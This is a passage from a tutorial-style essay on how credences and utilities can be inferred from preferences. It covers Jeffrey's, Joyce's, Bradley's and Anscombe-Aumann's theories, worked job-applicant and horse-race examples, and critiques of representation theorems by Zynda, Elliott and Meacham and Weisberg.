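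This resembles the rescaling that state-dependent utility allows in Savage's theory, but there the observer can choose a separate number for every state. In Jeffrey's theory, once he has fixed the zero and unit, he can choose only *c*, because the agent also compares outcomes in different states. If Mr Smith would rather hear "I have $50 and my wife has recovered" than "I have $100 and she has died", the observer can't rescale the two outcomes separately to reverse their order. But nobody could offer Mr Smith this choice, so the observer has to ask him which he would rather hear. Researchers also ask for this kind of preference when they give subjects, such as language models, forced choices between described outcomes.

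### What the ranking does settle

The multiplier depends only on a proposition's desirability, so it is the same for any two equally good propositions. If the applicant thinks one of them twice as likely as the other in the original pair, she does so in every pair that fits her preferences. For a proposition exactly as good as a certainty, the multiplier is 1, so its credence is the same in every such pair. If the applicant doesn't care how the coin lands, an observer can therefore find her credence that it will land heads.

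He has more trouble with propositions she does care about. The range of credences in getting the job that fit her preferences depends on how good the best possible news would be and how bad the worst would be, because *c* × des(*X*) + *d* has to remain positive for both. If nothing matters to her except the job, desirabilities run from −1 to 1.5, and *c* can be any number between −2/3 and 1. Her credence in getting the job is 0.4 × (1 + 1.5*c*), which can then take any value strictly between 0 and 1. If she cares about other things as well, the possible values are more limited:

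| Worst and best possible news | Possible credences in getting the job |
|---|---|
| −1 and 1.5 | between 0 and 1 |
| −2 and 3 | between 0.2 and 0.7 |
| −10 and 15 | between 0.36 and 0.46 |
| −1 and no upper limit | at least 0.4 but below 1 |
| no limit in either direction | exactly 0.4 |

In every row, getting the job still has desirability 1.5 and not getting it −1 in the original pair.

If two different credence functions fit the applicant's preferences, they must disagree about which of some propositions is more likely, so an observer can't always tell from her preferences which of two propositions she thinks more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from C. Villegas's theorem that, on an atomless algebra, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order are identical.

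### Desirability without limits

As the last row of the table shows, credences are unique if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, because any *c* other than 0 would then give some proposition a negative credence. If desirabilities are unbounded in only one direction, credences are not unique, because some nonzero *c* of the right sign avoids negative credences.

Joyce thinks no rational agent should have unbounded desirabilities, and gives the St. Petersburg paradox as a reason. In the paradox, a gamble yields 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize contributes 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The gamble would then be better than every prize it could yield, contrary to the idea behind Jeffrey's averaging.

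Savage's theory gives unique credences even though, as Fishburn notes, its utilities are bounded. So if each prize has the same utility in every state, an applicant with bounded utilities could have unique credences in Savage's theory but not in Jeffrey's.

### Adding a ranking of confidence

Joyce (1999) makes credences unique by giving the agent a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident she is of them. This ranking must satisfy de Finetti's laws of comparative likelihood and a continuity condition due to Villegas, and two further axioms connect it to her preferences. By Joyce's theorem, if all these conditions and Bolker's axioms hold, exactly one credence function fits both rankings.

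One of the connecting axioms extends impartiality to propositions that are not equally good. Suppose *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Z* is better than both and incompatible with both. If "*X* or *Z*" is nevertheless worse than "*Y* or *Z*", then adding *X* as an alternative to *Z* lowers the value more than adding *Y* does. Since *X* is no worse than *Y*, this can only be because *X* is more likely, so the axiom requires the agent to be at least as confident of *X* as of *Y*.

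The confidence ranking has to supply only one missing number, the value of *c*. Joyce's proof finds it from the credence in a single proposition. If P is a credence function that fits her preferences, and Q is the one that fits her confidence ranking, then for any proposition *X* whose desirability isn't 0,

*c* = (Q(*X*) − P(*X*)) / (P(*X*) × des(*X*))

If the applicant's confidence ranking puts her credence in getting the job at 0.7, then *c* = (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.4 × 1.5) = 0.5. This value of *c* transforms the original pair into the new one and determines her credences in everything else.

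An observer could measure that one credence with coin tosses that don't matter to her, since her preferences already fix her credences about them. He could ask whether she is more confident of getting the job than of a toss landing heads, then narrow the range with further tosses, as he did with bets in Savage's theory. But these are questions about confidence, so he is no longer inferring her beliefs from her preferences alone.

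### Adding conditionals

Richard Bradley's solution uses only preferences, but adds conditional propositions, such as "if I get the job, it will be in my home town", to the ranking. According to the abstract of *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, this yields a unique credence function and a desirability function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) proves a more general version.

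Suppose that the applicant would be glad to learn this conditional. It doesn't tell her whether she will get the job, so its value depends on how likely she thinks that is and how much she cares about the town. Bradley's rule, with desirability 0 for a certainty, is

des(if *X* then *Y*) = P(*X*) × (des(*X* and *Y*) − des(*X*))

In the original pair, a job in her home town has desirability 3, so the conditional has desirability 0.4 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.6. Suppose she finds the conditional exactly as good as some ordinary piece of news with desirability 0.6.

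The new pair gives her a credence of 0.7 in getting the job, and lowers the desirability of a job in her home town to 3/2.5 = 1.2. The conditional is then worth 0.7 × (1.2 − 0.86), or about 0.24, while the ordinary news is worth 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. If the new pair were correct, she would therefore prefer the ordinary news. Since she is indifferent between the two, the observer can reject the new pair, although it fits all her preferences among ordinary propositions.

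Bradley uses this framework to relate Jeffrey's theory to Savage's. We can read a Savage act as a set of conditionals, such as "if the egg is good, I get a six-egg omelet; if it is rotten, I get nothing". Jeffrey's formula applies to ordinary propositions and Savage's to sets of conditionals, so Bradley regards them as parts of one theory. He also avoids Savage's assumption that each consequence has the same value in every state, although he needs neutral propositions like Ramsey's.

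Bradley's method relies on Ernest Adams's thesis that a rational credence in "if *X* then *Y*" equals the credence in *Y* given *X*. David Lewis and others proved that this cannot hold in general if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions, so Bradley gives conditionals a different logic. He also assumes, as in his reconstruction of Ramsey's proof, that adding some further condition can make any proposition exactly as good as any other. Joyce objects that this is as hard to accept as Savage's constant acts. Bradley agrees that the assumption is strong, but says it only makes the proof easier.

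Another of Bradley's axioms implies that for every good prospect there is one twice as good, and for every bad one there is one twice as bad. Desirabilities would then have no limit in either direction, so credences would be unique even without conditionals. Bradley says he could restrict the axiom to prospects within certain bounds, though the proof would be harder. The job example doesn't need unlimited desirabilities, so conditionals can help determine credences even when an agent's desirabilities are bounded.

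It is also unclear how anyone would observe these preferences. In the abstract of *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Bradley says that an agent's choices among conditional options are enough to determine her beliefs and desires. In the later paper, he doubts that preferences among conditionals can be read as choices, because choices reflect attitudes to conditionals only indirectly.

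### Is the non-uniqueness a defect?

The observer can use any of the fitting pairs to predict the applicant's preferences among ordinary propositions. He also can't narrow down the pairs by waiting for her to learn something. If she learns *E* and updates her credences by conditionalization, her new preference between *A* and *B* is the same as her old preference between "*A* and *E*" and "*B* and *E*", and all the fitting pairs agree on that. But a friend who wants to know whether she expects to get the job needs to know whether her credence is 0.4 or 0.7.

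Bradley's dissertation treats the non-uniqueness as a precise statement of the problem that behaviour doesn't determine beliefs and desires. On this reading, Jeffrey's theory correctly describes the observer's ignorance, and belief–desire holism holds even when the observer knows infinitely many preferences. Jeffrey did not insist that an agent's beliefs have a unique numerical representation.

The non-uniqueness is more serious for anyone who hopes, as Ramsey did, to derive the laws of probability from rational preference. Joyce proves that if desirabilities are bounded, an agent's preferences can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms while her confidence ranking matches no probability function. For example, the applicant might be more confident of getting the job than of a coin landing heads, and also more confident of not getting it than of the coin landing tails, which breaks the laws of probability.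 But if she cares only about the job, her preferences do not determine either comparison, so they do not conflict with her confidence ranking.

A defender of Ramsey's project could deny that the applicant has any beliefs beyond those her preferences determine. Joyce answers that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. This is persuasive. In the table, a wider range of credences fits the applicant's preferences when she cares about less, but caring about less is no reason to have vaguer beliefs. So, as Joyce concludes, the laws of probability need a separate justification.

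Joyce also claims that other theories do no better, because their uniqueness is "mostly smoke and mirrors". To compare the likelihoods of two events, these theories need prospects whose outcomes are equally good whichever event occurs, and there may be no such prospects when the events matter a great deal. This was a fair complaint about Savage's constant acts, but since Gaifman and Liu's work an observer needs only two prizes, such as $10 and nothing. Ten dollars is probably worth about the same to the applicant whether or not she gets the job, so her small bets should give a good estimate of her credence.

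Jeffrey's theory can describe such bets too, since "I accept a bet on getting the job" is a proposition. Suppose she can accept a bet that would add 1 to the desirability of getting the job and change nothing otherwise. Suppose also that, in the original pair, accepting the bet is no evidence about the job, so her credence in getting the job given that she accepts is still 0.4. By Bolker's formula, this conditional credence in the new pair is 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 × 2.5) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.75, compared with an overall credence of 0.7. The new pair therefore fits only if she takes accepting the bet as evidence that she will get the job. An observer who assumes that it is no evidence, as Savage in effect did, can reject the new pair. The assumption is reasonable for a small private bet, but not if she is betting with the person who decides whom to hire.

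## What do lotteries with known probabilities add?

Someone's choices usually depend on two things an observer doesn't know, her credences and her utilities. If she already accepts the probabilities of the outcomes, as she might for a spin of a fair roulette wheel, only her utilities are unknown. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices among such lotteries are enough to measure utilities. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann used these lotteries to measure credences in events that have no agreed probability, such as a particular horse winning a race.

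### Utilities from given probabilities

An objective lottery is an option whose prizes come with given probabilities, such as a 70% chance of the holiday and a 30% chance of nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent who ranks all such lotteries. The University of Pittsburgh's *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) states their theorem with four axioms:

- Completeness and transitivity: these are the two conditions in Savage's P1, applied to lotteries instead of acts.
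- Independence: if she prefers *L* to *M*, she also prefers a chance of *L* to the same chance of *M*, when both come with the same alternative *N*.
- The Archimedean axiom: if she prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, then some mixture of *L* and *N* is better than *M*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *M*.

Her preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose probability-weighted averages rank the lotteries as she does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Fishburn explains that independence makes the utility of a lottery an average, while the Archimedean axiom ensures that real numbers are enough to represent that utility.

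Suppose again that the holiday has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, and an observer wants to know the utility of a bicycle. The agent prefers the bicycle to a 60% chance of the holiday, but prefers an 80% chance of the holiday to the bicycle. The observer tries chances in between and finds that the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and a 70% chance of the holiday, so the bicycle has utility 0.7.

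The observer can now predict her other choices. The book has utility 0.5 and the pen 0.25. If someone offers her an even chance of the bicycle or the pen, independence lets him replace the bicycle with a 70% chance of the holiday and the pen with a 25% chance. Her overall chance of the holiday is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475. The book is as good as a 50% chance of the holiday, so she should prefer it to the gamble.

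Independence resembles Savage's P2, and the popular Allais choices violate both. In both of Allais's pairs, the person chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of a lottery that pays $5 million ten times out of eleven. The pairs differ only in the prize for the other 89%.

### Horse lotteries and roulette lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent is given the probabilities, so it does not cover bets on a horse race. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, quote Anscombe and Aumann's distinction between a logical sense of "probability", which means roughly plausibility, and a physical sense, which people can determine by counting successes in repeated trials. Anscombe and Aumann wanted to define a person's credences in terms of physical probabilities.

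They called an option with given probabilities a roulette lottery. A horse lottery is a ticket whose prize is a roulette lottery that depends on which horse wins. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are running, and exactly one will win. A ticket might give a 50% chance of the holiday if Ash wins, the book if Birch wins and nothing if Cedar wins. A guaranteed prize, such as the book, counts as a roulette lottery with a 100% chance of that prize.

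The agent has one ranking of roulette lotteries over ordinary prizes and another of roulette lotteries whose prizes are tickets. Anscombe and Aumann assumed that both rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that there is a best prize and a worst prize, which here are the holiday and nothing. Two further axioms connect the rankings.

Monotonicity requires that replacing a ticket's roulette lottery for one horse with another that is at least as good produces a ticket at least as good as the original. For example, replacing the book with the bicycle as the prize if Birch wins cannot make the ticket worse for someone who prefers the bicycle.

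Reversal of order requires the agent not to care whether the croupier spins the wheel before or after the race. Suppose a spin before the race gives her one of two tickets with equal probability. One pays the holiday if Ash wins, and the other pays it if Birch wins. She could instead have a single ticket that entitles her to a spin after the race if either horse wins, with a 50% chance of the holiday. Either way, she has a 50% chance of the holiday if Ash or Birch wins and no chance if Cedar wins, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent. Drèze weakened this axiom for agents who, like his archer, can influence the outcome, but most people who bet on horses cannot.

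### Measuring a credence with a wheel

The observer offers the agent a choice between the holiday if Ash wins and a roulette chance of the same holiday. She prefers the bet on Ash to a 20% chance, prefers a 40% chance to the bet on Ash, and is indifferent at 30%. The value of the holiday cancels, as it did in Ramsey's test for credence ½, so her credence that Ash will win is 0.3, and the observer would get the same answer with the book as the prize.

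Suppose he repeats the procedure and finds that her credences are 0.5 for Birch and 0.2 for Cedar. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, describe a check on these numbers. She should find an offer of the holiday if either Ash or Birch wins as good as an 80% chance of it, because 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

People who make the popular Ellsberg choices fail this check. Someone might find a bet on black and a bet on yellow each as good as a 25% chance of the prize, but find a bet on "black or yellow" as good as its known chance of two thirds. The observer can still use the wheel to assign each bet a number, but the numbers for black and yellow sum to 50% instead of two thirds, so they can't all be probabilities.

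### The proof

So far the observer has measured credences one horse at a time. Anscombe and Aumann still had to prove that the agent ranks every ticket by its expected utility, including tickets that pay different prizes for different horses. The LessWrong forum post *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann* outlines their short proof.

Take a ticket that pays the book if Ash wins, the pen if Birch wins and nothing if Cedar wins.

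1. The book is as good as a 50% chance of the holiday, and the pen is as good as a 25% chance. By monotonicity, the ticket is therefore as good as one that pays a 50% chance of the holiday if Ash wins, a 25% chance if Birch wins and nothing if Cedar wins.
2. By reversal of order, this second ticket is as good as a spin before the race that gives her a 50% chance of a bet on Ash, a 25% chance of a bet on Birch and a 25% chance of nothing. Each bet pays the holiday if its horse wins.
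3. The spin is a roulette lottery over tickets, so its utility is the average utility of those tickets. The bet on Ash has utility 0.3 and the bet on Birch has utility 0.5, so the average is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275.

This equals the expected utility of the original ticket, which is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0. In general, write *pᵢ* for the utility of a bet on horse *i* and *u*(*Rᵢ*) for the utility of the roulette lottery that a ticket pays if horse *i* wins. The same steps show that

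utility of the ticket = Σ *pᵢ* × *u*(*Rᵢ*)

The second step used the utilities 0.5 and 0.25 as chances, so their sum can't be more than 1. If a ticket's utilities add up to *t*, a number greater than 1, the observer can consider a spin that gives her the ticket with probability 1/*t* and nothing otherwise. This divides all the utilities by *t*, so the proof applies to the spin. He can then multiply the result by *t* to find the utility of the ticket.

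The numbers *pᵢ* also add up to 1. A ticket that pays the holiday whichever horse wins is as good as the holiday, so its utility is 1. Its utility is also the sum of the *pᵢ*, by the formula. According to UCLA's *Subjective Probability*, the theorem holds for any finite number of outcomes, and the probabilities are unique as long as the agent prefers at least one roulette lottery to another.

### Why a few states are enough

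Savage needed infinitely many states because he measured the probability of an event by comparing it with small, equally likely sets of states. Anscombe and Aumann's agent compares events with chances on a roulette wheel instead, so their theorem works even for a race between two horses. The mathematics is also simpler, and Sarin and Wakker attribute the approach's popularity to its transparent axioms and simple proofs.

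The agent still needs infinitely many preferences, because there are infinitely many roulette lotteries. Many of her options are also imaginary. In one of Sarin and Wakker's examples, a bettor can stake $1 on the first of three horses, stake $1 on the second or not bet. Depending on the race, he can gain $9, gain $1, break even or lose $1. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to assign these four results to the three horses (Sarin and Wakker miscount them as 81), and Anscombe and Aumann's theory requires him to rank them all. In one of them, he gains $9 whichever horse wins, which no bookmaker would offer. He must also rank every ticket whose prizes are lotteries over these results.

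Sarin and Wakker's own version needs only six imaginary bets in this example, along with ordinary roulette lotteries over the four results. Their tickets pay prizes instead of further lotteries. They assume that if a bet on each horse is as good as a particular roulette chance, then a ticket that pays different prizes for different horses is as good as a roulette lottery that pays the same prizes with those chances. This makes the reversal axiom unnecessary, but it comes close to assuming the expected utility formula outright. Sarin and Wakker acknowledge that some readers may find their axioms unsatisfactory for this reason, and they offer an alternative based on dominance.

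### What the observer has assumed

When the observer concluded that the agent's credence in Ash was 0.3, he assumed that her credence in winning on the wheel equalled the stated 30%. If she suspects the wheel is rigged and thinks her chance of winning is 20%, her indifference shows that her credence in Ash is 0.2. Researchers who write probabilities into a language model's prompt likewise assume that the model's credences match the stated probabilities.

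The proof also assumes that the agent reduces compound lotteries, treating a 50% chance of a 50% chance as a 25% chance. A gambler who enjoys the suspense of a second spin might not, and people who dislike unknown chances may have a better reason not to. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) consider a coin and an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls. A bet pays $10 if the coin lands heads and the ball drawn is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. Once the ball's colour is known, the coin gives an even chance of $10, as in an ordinary bet on heads. But if the coin lands first, the agent is left betting on a colour whose chance she does not know. She might therefore prefer the ordinary bet on heads, a preference that Anscombe and Aumann's axioms forbid.

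Most economists now use a version of the theory, derived from Fishburn's work, that drops the reversal axiom. The agent ranks only tickets, and mixing two tickets means mixing what they pay for each horse, as the HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains. An early spin and a late spin then produce the same ticket, so the theory cannot describe someone who prefers one to the other. According to *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024), this restriction is harmless for people who maximise subjective expected utility but excludes plausible choices by people averse to unknown chances.

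Finally, the observer assumed that the holiday is worth the same to the agent whichever horse wins. Without this assumption, other credences would fit her choices equally well if her utilities were rescaled to match. Monotonicity does not guarantee the assumption, because it ensures only that she ranks roulette lotteries in the same order whichever horse wins.

### The wheel and Ramsey's neutral proposition

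The wheel, like Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition, is meant to provide a known credence in something the agent doesn't care about in itself. If she has a lucky number and enjoys seeing it come up, the wheel is not neutral.

Ramsey's proposition supplies only one credence, ½, so he had to measure utilities by finding one midpoint after another. Fishburn notes that this requires infinitely many prizes, with arbitrarily small differences in value. A wheel can supply any chance directly, so two prizes are enough to measure credences. Suppes published a theory in 1956 that combines an even-chance event like Ramsey's with Savage's acts. It allows any set of states, but it also requires infinitely many prizes.

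These theories all require something that can be divided as finely as necessary. Savage divided the states, Ramsey and Suppes divided the range of prizes, and Anscombe and Aumann divided the wheel. A wheel is by far the easiest to provide. However, Anscombe and Aumann took the agent's credences about the wheel for granted, whereas Ramsey used her preferences to establish that her credence in his proposition was ½.

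### Does the method presuppose what it measures?

Fishburn reports that David Krantz and his colleagues criticised such theories in 1971 for assuming probabilities in advance instead of deriving them from preferences. The objection is especially serious for anyone who thinks that all probabilities are degrees of belief, because the 30% chance on the wheel is then one of the agent's credences, and the observer has assumed it in order to explain another.

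Defenders can answer that every measurement needs a standard. Bastianello and Vergopoulos describe objective probability as a yardstick. Someone who measures a table with a yardstick has to accept the length of the stick, but still has to measure the table. Similarly, the observer makes an assumption about the wheel, but still has to find out from the agent's choices how likely she thinks Ash is to win.

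This answers the charge of circularity, but the observer cannot check his standard here as he could check a yardstick against other people's. The standard he needs is the agent's own credence about the wheel, which he cannot see. A fair wheel is not enough if she doubts that it is fair.

John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer proposed a way to test this in the 1960s. Their device picks a random point in a square, and they required the agent to be indifferent between bets that pay the same prize if the point falls in regions of equal area. With a wheel, the observer could mark ten equal sectors and offer the agent the same prize on any one of them. If she doesn't care which sector she gets, her credence that the wheel will stop in one of any three given sectors must be 0.3.

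She might instead suspect that the casino will sometimes refuse to pay. This would make a bet on any one sector as unattractive as a bet on any other, so the test would not detect it. The observer could check for this by offering her a choice between the prize itself and a spin that pays the prize wherever it lands. If she trusts the casino, she should be indifferent.

With these tests, the observer infers her credences about the wheel from her preferences instead of assuming them, much as he did with coin tosses in Savage's theory. He still has to assume that the prize is worth the same to her wherever the wheel stops. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2003) goes further and uses no given probabilities. It defines mixtures of acts from preferences alone, and these mixtures have the same algebraic properties as Anscombe and Aumann's. The definition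 also works for many agents who do not maximise expected utility.

The objection therefore matters most to someone who, like Ramsey, wants to explain what a degree of belief is, since that explanation should not assume degrees of belief. An observer who only wants to know how likely a bettor thinks a horse is to win can use the wheel if he first checks that she trusts it.

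## Could the same preferences come from a different decision rule?

Every method so far assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. If she might follow some other rule, the observer has a third unknown besides her credences and utilities. In that case, even a complete ranking of acts that satisfies all of Savage's axioms does not determine her credences.

### Credences from 1 to 10

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda gave an example of the same preferences coming from a different decision rule. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, and *p* is the probability function that fits them. Zynda described her as having the credences *b* = 9*p* + 1 instead. Her credence is then 1 in an impossible proposition, 10 in a certain one and 5.5 in a fair coin landing heads. These credences don't add up as probabilities do, because for two incompatible propositions *b*(*A* or *B*)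 equals *b*(*A*) + *b*(*B*) − 1.

The ordinary expected utility formula can rank options incorrectly if we replace *p* with *b*. Suppose *p* is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather, so *b* is 3.7 and 7.3. The agent can choose the book for certain (utility 0.5) or a ticket that gives her the holiday if it rains (utility 1) and the pen if it stays dry (utility 0.25). The ticket's expected utility is 0.475, so she prefers the book. But weighting the utilities by *b* gives 3.7 × 1 + 7.3 × 0.25 = 5.525 for the ticket and 3.7 × 0.5 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 5.5 for the book, which ranks the ticket higher.

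Zynda therefore changed the rule as well. Elliott writes it out in the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*:

value of an act = Σ [*b*(*E*) × *u*(*E*) − *u*(*E*)]

Here *u*(*E*) is the utility of what the act yields in event *E*. Since *b* − 1 = 9*p*, the new value is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all acts in the same order:

| Option | Expected utility with *p* | Adjusted rule with *b* |
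|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 | (3.7 − 1) + (1.825 − 0.25) = 4.275 |
| Book | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5 | (1.85 − 0.5) + (3.65 − 0.5) = 4.5 |

The new credences don't have to be a linear function of the old ones. Elliott also considers 10 to the power *p*, which again runs from 1 to 10 but is only about 3.2 for an even chance. The matching rule raises each credence to the power of its outcome's utility and multiplies the results. The ticket then scores about 2.99 and the book about 3.16.

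### A different mind or a different scale?

Zynda's example threatens Savage's measurements only if *b* and *p* describe different states of mind. Alan Hájek treated them as rivals and asked why we should prefer the probabilities. Elliott answers that they are rivals only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on someone's credences, a view he calls numerical realism.

He compares credence to length. If we lay a 1-metre rod and a 2-metre rod end to end, their lengths add up to 3 metres. We could instead label every rod with 10 to the power of its length. The two rods would then be labelled 10 and 100, and together they would be labelled 1,000, so we would multiply the labels instead of adding them. We would also have to rewrite every physical law that involves length, but the rods would be the same.

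Elliott defends what he calls structural realism, the view that credences are real and help to cause preferences, but that many sets of numbers can describe them. Two descriptions are equivalent if we can translate the credences and the utilities separately, number by number, and every combination of the two still yields the same preferences. Zynda's description passes this test because it turns every credence of 0.3 into 3.7 and leaves the utilities unchanged. State-dependent rescaling fails it because the same prize gets a different new utility in each state, so no single translation of the utilities exists.

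This verdict seems right for Zynda's example, which changes how the agent's mental state is described more than it changes the state itself. Rules that treat caution as a separate factor are a more serious problem for the observer.

### Caution that looks like doubt

The economist John Quiggin and the philosopher Lara Buchak have proposed rules that add a risk function, *r*, to credences and utilities. It turns each credence into a weight, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If an agent's credence in getting the better of two prizes is *c*, the gamble's value is

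u(worse) + *r*(*c*) × (u(better) − u(worse))

She starts with the utility she is sure to get, then adds the possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*c*). If there are more than two prizes, she adds each further improvement, weighted by *r* of her credence in getting at least that much. This is expected utility when *r*(*c*) = *c*, and she is cautious when *r*(*c*) is lower than *c*.

Such a rule can explain the popular Allais choices, which expected utility theory cannot fit with any assignment of utilities. Suppose *r*(*c*) = *c*², and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she chooses 1A, the certain $1 million. Gamble 2A is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and 2B is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses 2B, the chance of $5 million.

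But a third function gives the observer more ways to explain a choice. Bob, from Neth's example, will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads. Any of these descriptions fits:

| Description | Credence in heads | Utility of money | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.1 | equal to the amount | expected utility |
| Soon satisfied | 0.5 | 10 cents is worth half as much as a dollar | expected utility |
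| Cautious | 0.5 | equal to the amount | risk-weighted, with *r*(0.5) = 0.1 |

We can rule out the first description by offering Bob a bet on tails. If he doubted that the coin would land heads, he would pay up to 90 cents for this bet, but he believes the coin is fair and again pays only 10 cents.

The other two are harder to tell apart. Suppose the soon-satisfied Bob's utility is the amount of money to the power 0.301, and the cautious Bob's risk function is *r*(*c*) = *c* to the power 3.32, which is 1/0.301. Then both pay the same price for every bet that yields either one prize or nothing. For a quarter chance of a dollar, for example, both pay about 1 cent. They pay different prices when the bet guarantees some money. If a coin toss pays $2 for heads and $1 for tails, the cautious Bob pays up to $1.10, while the soon-satisfied Bob pays up to about $1.44.

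So the right choices can separate caution from diminishing utility, as long as Bob's credences obey the laws of probability. Without that assumption, the observer can't determine credences and *r* separately, because credences affect the rule only through *r*(*c*). Suppose an agent's preferences fit expected utility with a credence of 0.25 in rain. They also fit a credence of 0.5 in rain with *r*(*c*) = *c*², since 0.5² = 0.25. By replacing every credence with its square root, the observer can describe anyone who obeys Savage's axioms as more confident but also more cautious, with the same preferences. The new credences break the laws of probability, since the agent's credence in dry weather would be about 0.87, and her credences in rain and dry weather would add up to more than 1.

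Elliott doesn't regard this as a mere change of notation, because on the usual reading only one of the two descriptions is of a cautious person. He also considers a reading on which the credences in expected utility theory already combine confidence and caution. On that reading, an observer could predict an agent's bets just as well, but couldn't tell from her credences alone how likely she thinks it is to rain.

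### From a fitting description to a true one

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what credences and utilities are. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. An observer who applies Savage's theorem to his preferences will attribute to him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

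Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem does not rule out a mind in this state, and that ruling it out takes a further assumption. If that assumption is a claim about human psychology, they think the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to save the same $10 on a $2,295 computer. An observer could add the pleasure of a bargain to their utilities, but if he explains away every odd choice this way, "utility" just means whatever part of a preference belief does not explain.

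A weaker claim is that the theorems describe people approximately. But according to Meacham and Weisberg, equally general rival theories, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, predict choices better. An even weaker claim is that the theorems would describe us correctly if we satisfied the axioms. Psychologists have never met anyone who does, and Meacham and Weisberg see no reason to assume that such people's preferences would have to come from maximizing expected utility.

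We could instead define credences and utilities as the numbers that the theorem yields. On this definition, most people have neither, since they violate the axioms. Anyone who has them maximises expected utility automatically, so advising her to do so would be pointless.

Meacham and Weisberg make a similar objection to using the theorems to justify expected utility as a norm. The usual argument is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that people should maximise expected utility by their own credences and utilities. Suppose that, by Jones's own credences and utilities, drinking the fine whisky in front of him is his best option, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may be the same as those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, in which case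 they satisfy all the axioms.

David Christensen tried to close this gap by adding the norm that if you are more confident of one event than of another, you should prefer to bet on the first. But this norm only requires a person's credences to match the order of her preferences among bets, and Meacham and Weisberg point out that many functions that aren't probabilities, such as the square roots above, have the same order. The argument still fails under structural realism, because someone could have credences of 0.5 and 0.87 on the ordinary scale.

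They propose that psychologists investigate what credences and utilities are, and that philosophers defend the norms by weighing arguments and judgements about cases, as they do with ethical principles.

### Choosing among the descriptions

An observer can still look for evidence that favors one description, such as how the agent ranks events by confidence, which Joyce added to Jeffrey's theory. If she is as confident of rain as of dry weather, her credence in rain can't be 0.8. But taking the square root of each credence leaves the order of events unchanged, so this ranking alone does not rule out the square-root credences. The observer also has to assume that her credences obey the laws of probability, which Ramsey hoped to derive rather than assume. If her ranking includes enough coin tosses, only one set of credences then fits it, and the observer can use her bets to work out how cautious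 she is.

Zynda went further and concluded that only the ranking is real. Stefánsson (2016) similarly holds that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees of belief are not. Meacham and Weisberg object that the sizes of credences explain things that a ranking can't, such as how quickly you choose between bets. You would instantly stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between staking it on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one.

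But a ranking can fix exact numbers, as in Savage's theorem, and sometimes a few states are enough. In an example from *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, one of four states is as likely as the other three together, and those three are equally likely. The probabilities must then be 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the first state is three times as likely as any of the others. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some versions of his view can make sense of "twice as confident". Comparisons between people are harder, since two people can rank all events alike. Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, argues that a purely comparative view can't account for them.

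Another reply is that credences and utilities are whatever best systematises a person's behaviour, so there is no hidden fact for the observer to miss. This is hard to accept if "behaviour" covers only choices among acts. Mr Smith's bets fit a credence of either one half or two thirds in his wife's survival, and she had good reason to ask which he had. If "behaviour" also covers what people say, fear and are surprised by, Holmes would probably give himself away. The reply is then more plausible, but preferences are only part of the evidence.

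The observer could also choose the simplest description. Expected utility with a credence of 0.25 is simpler than a credence of 0.5 with a risk function that offsets the higher credence. This method works less well for Bob, because his two remaining descriptions each need one unusual exponent. It works even worse when the observer knows nothing about the agent's decision rule.

### Planners and rewards

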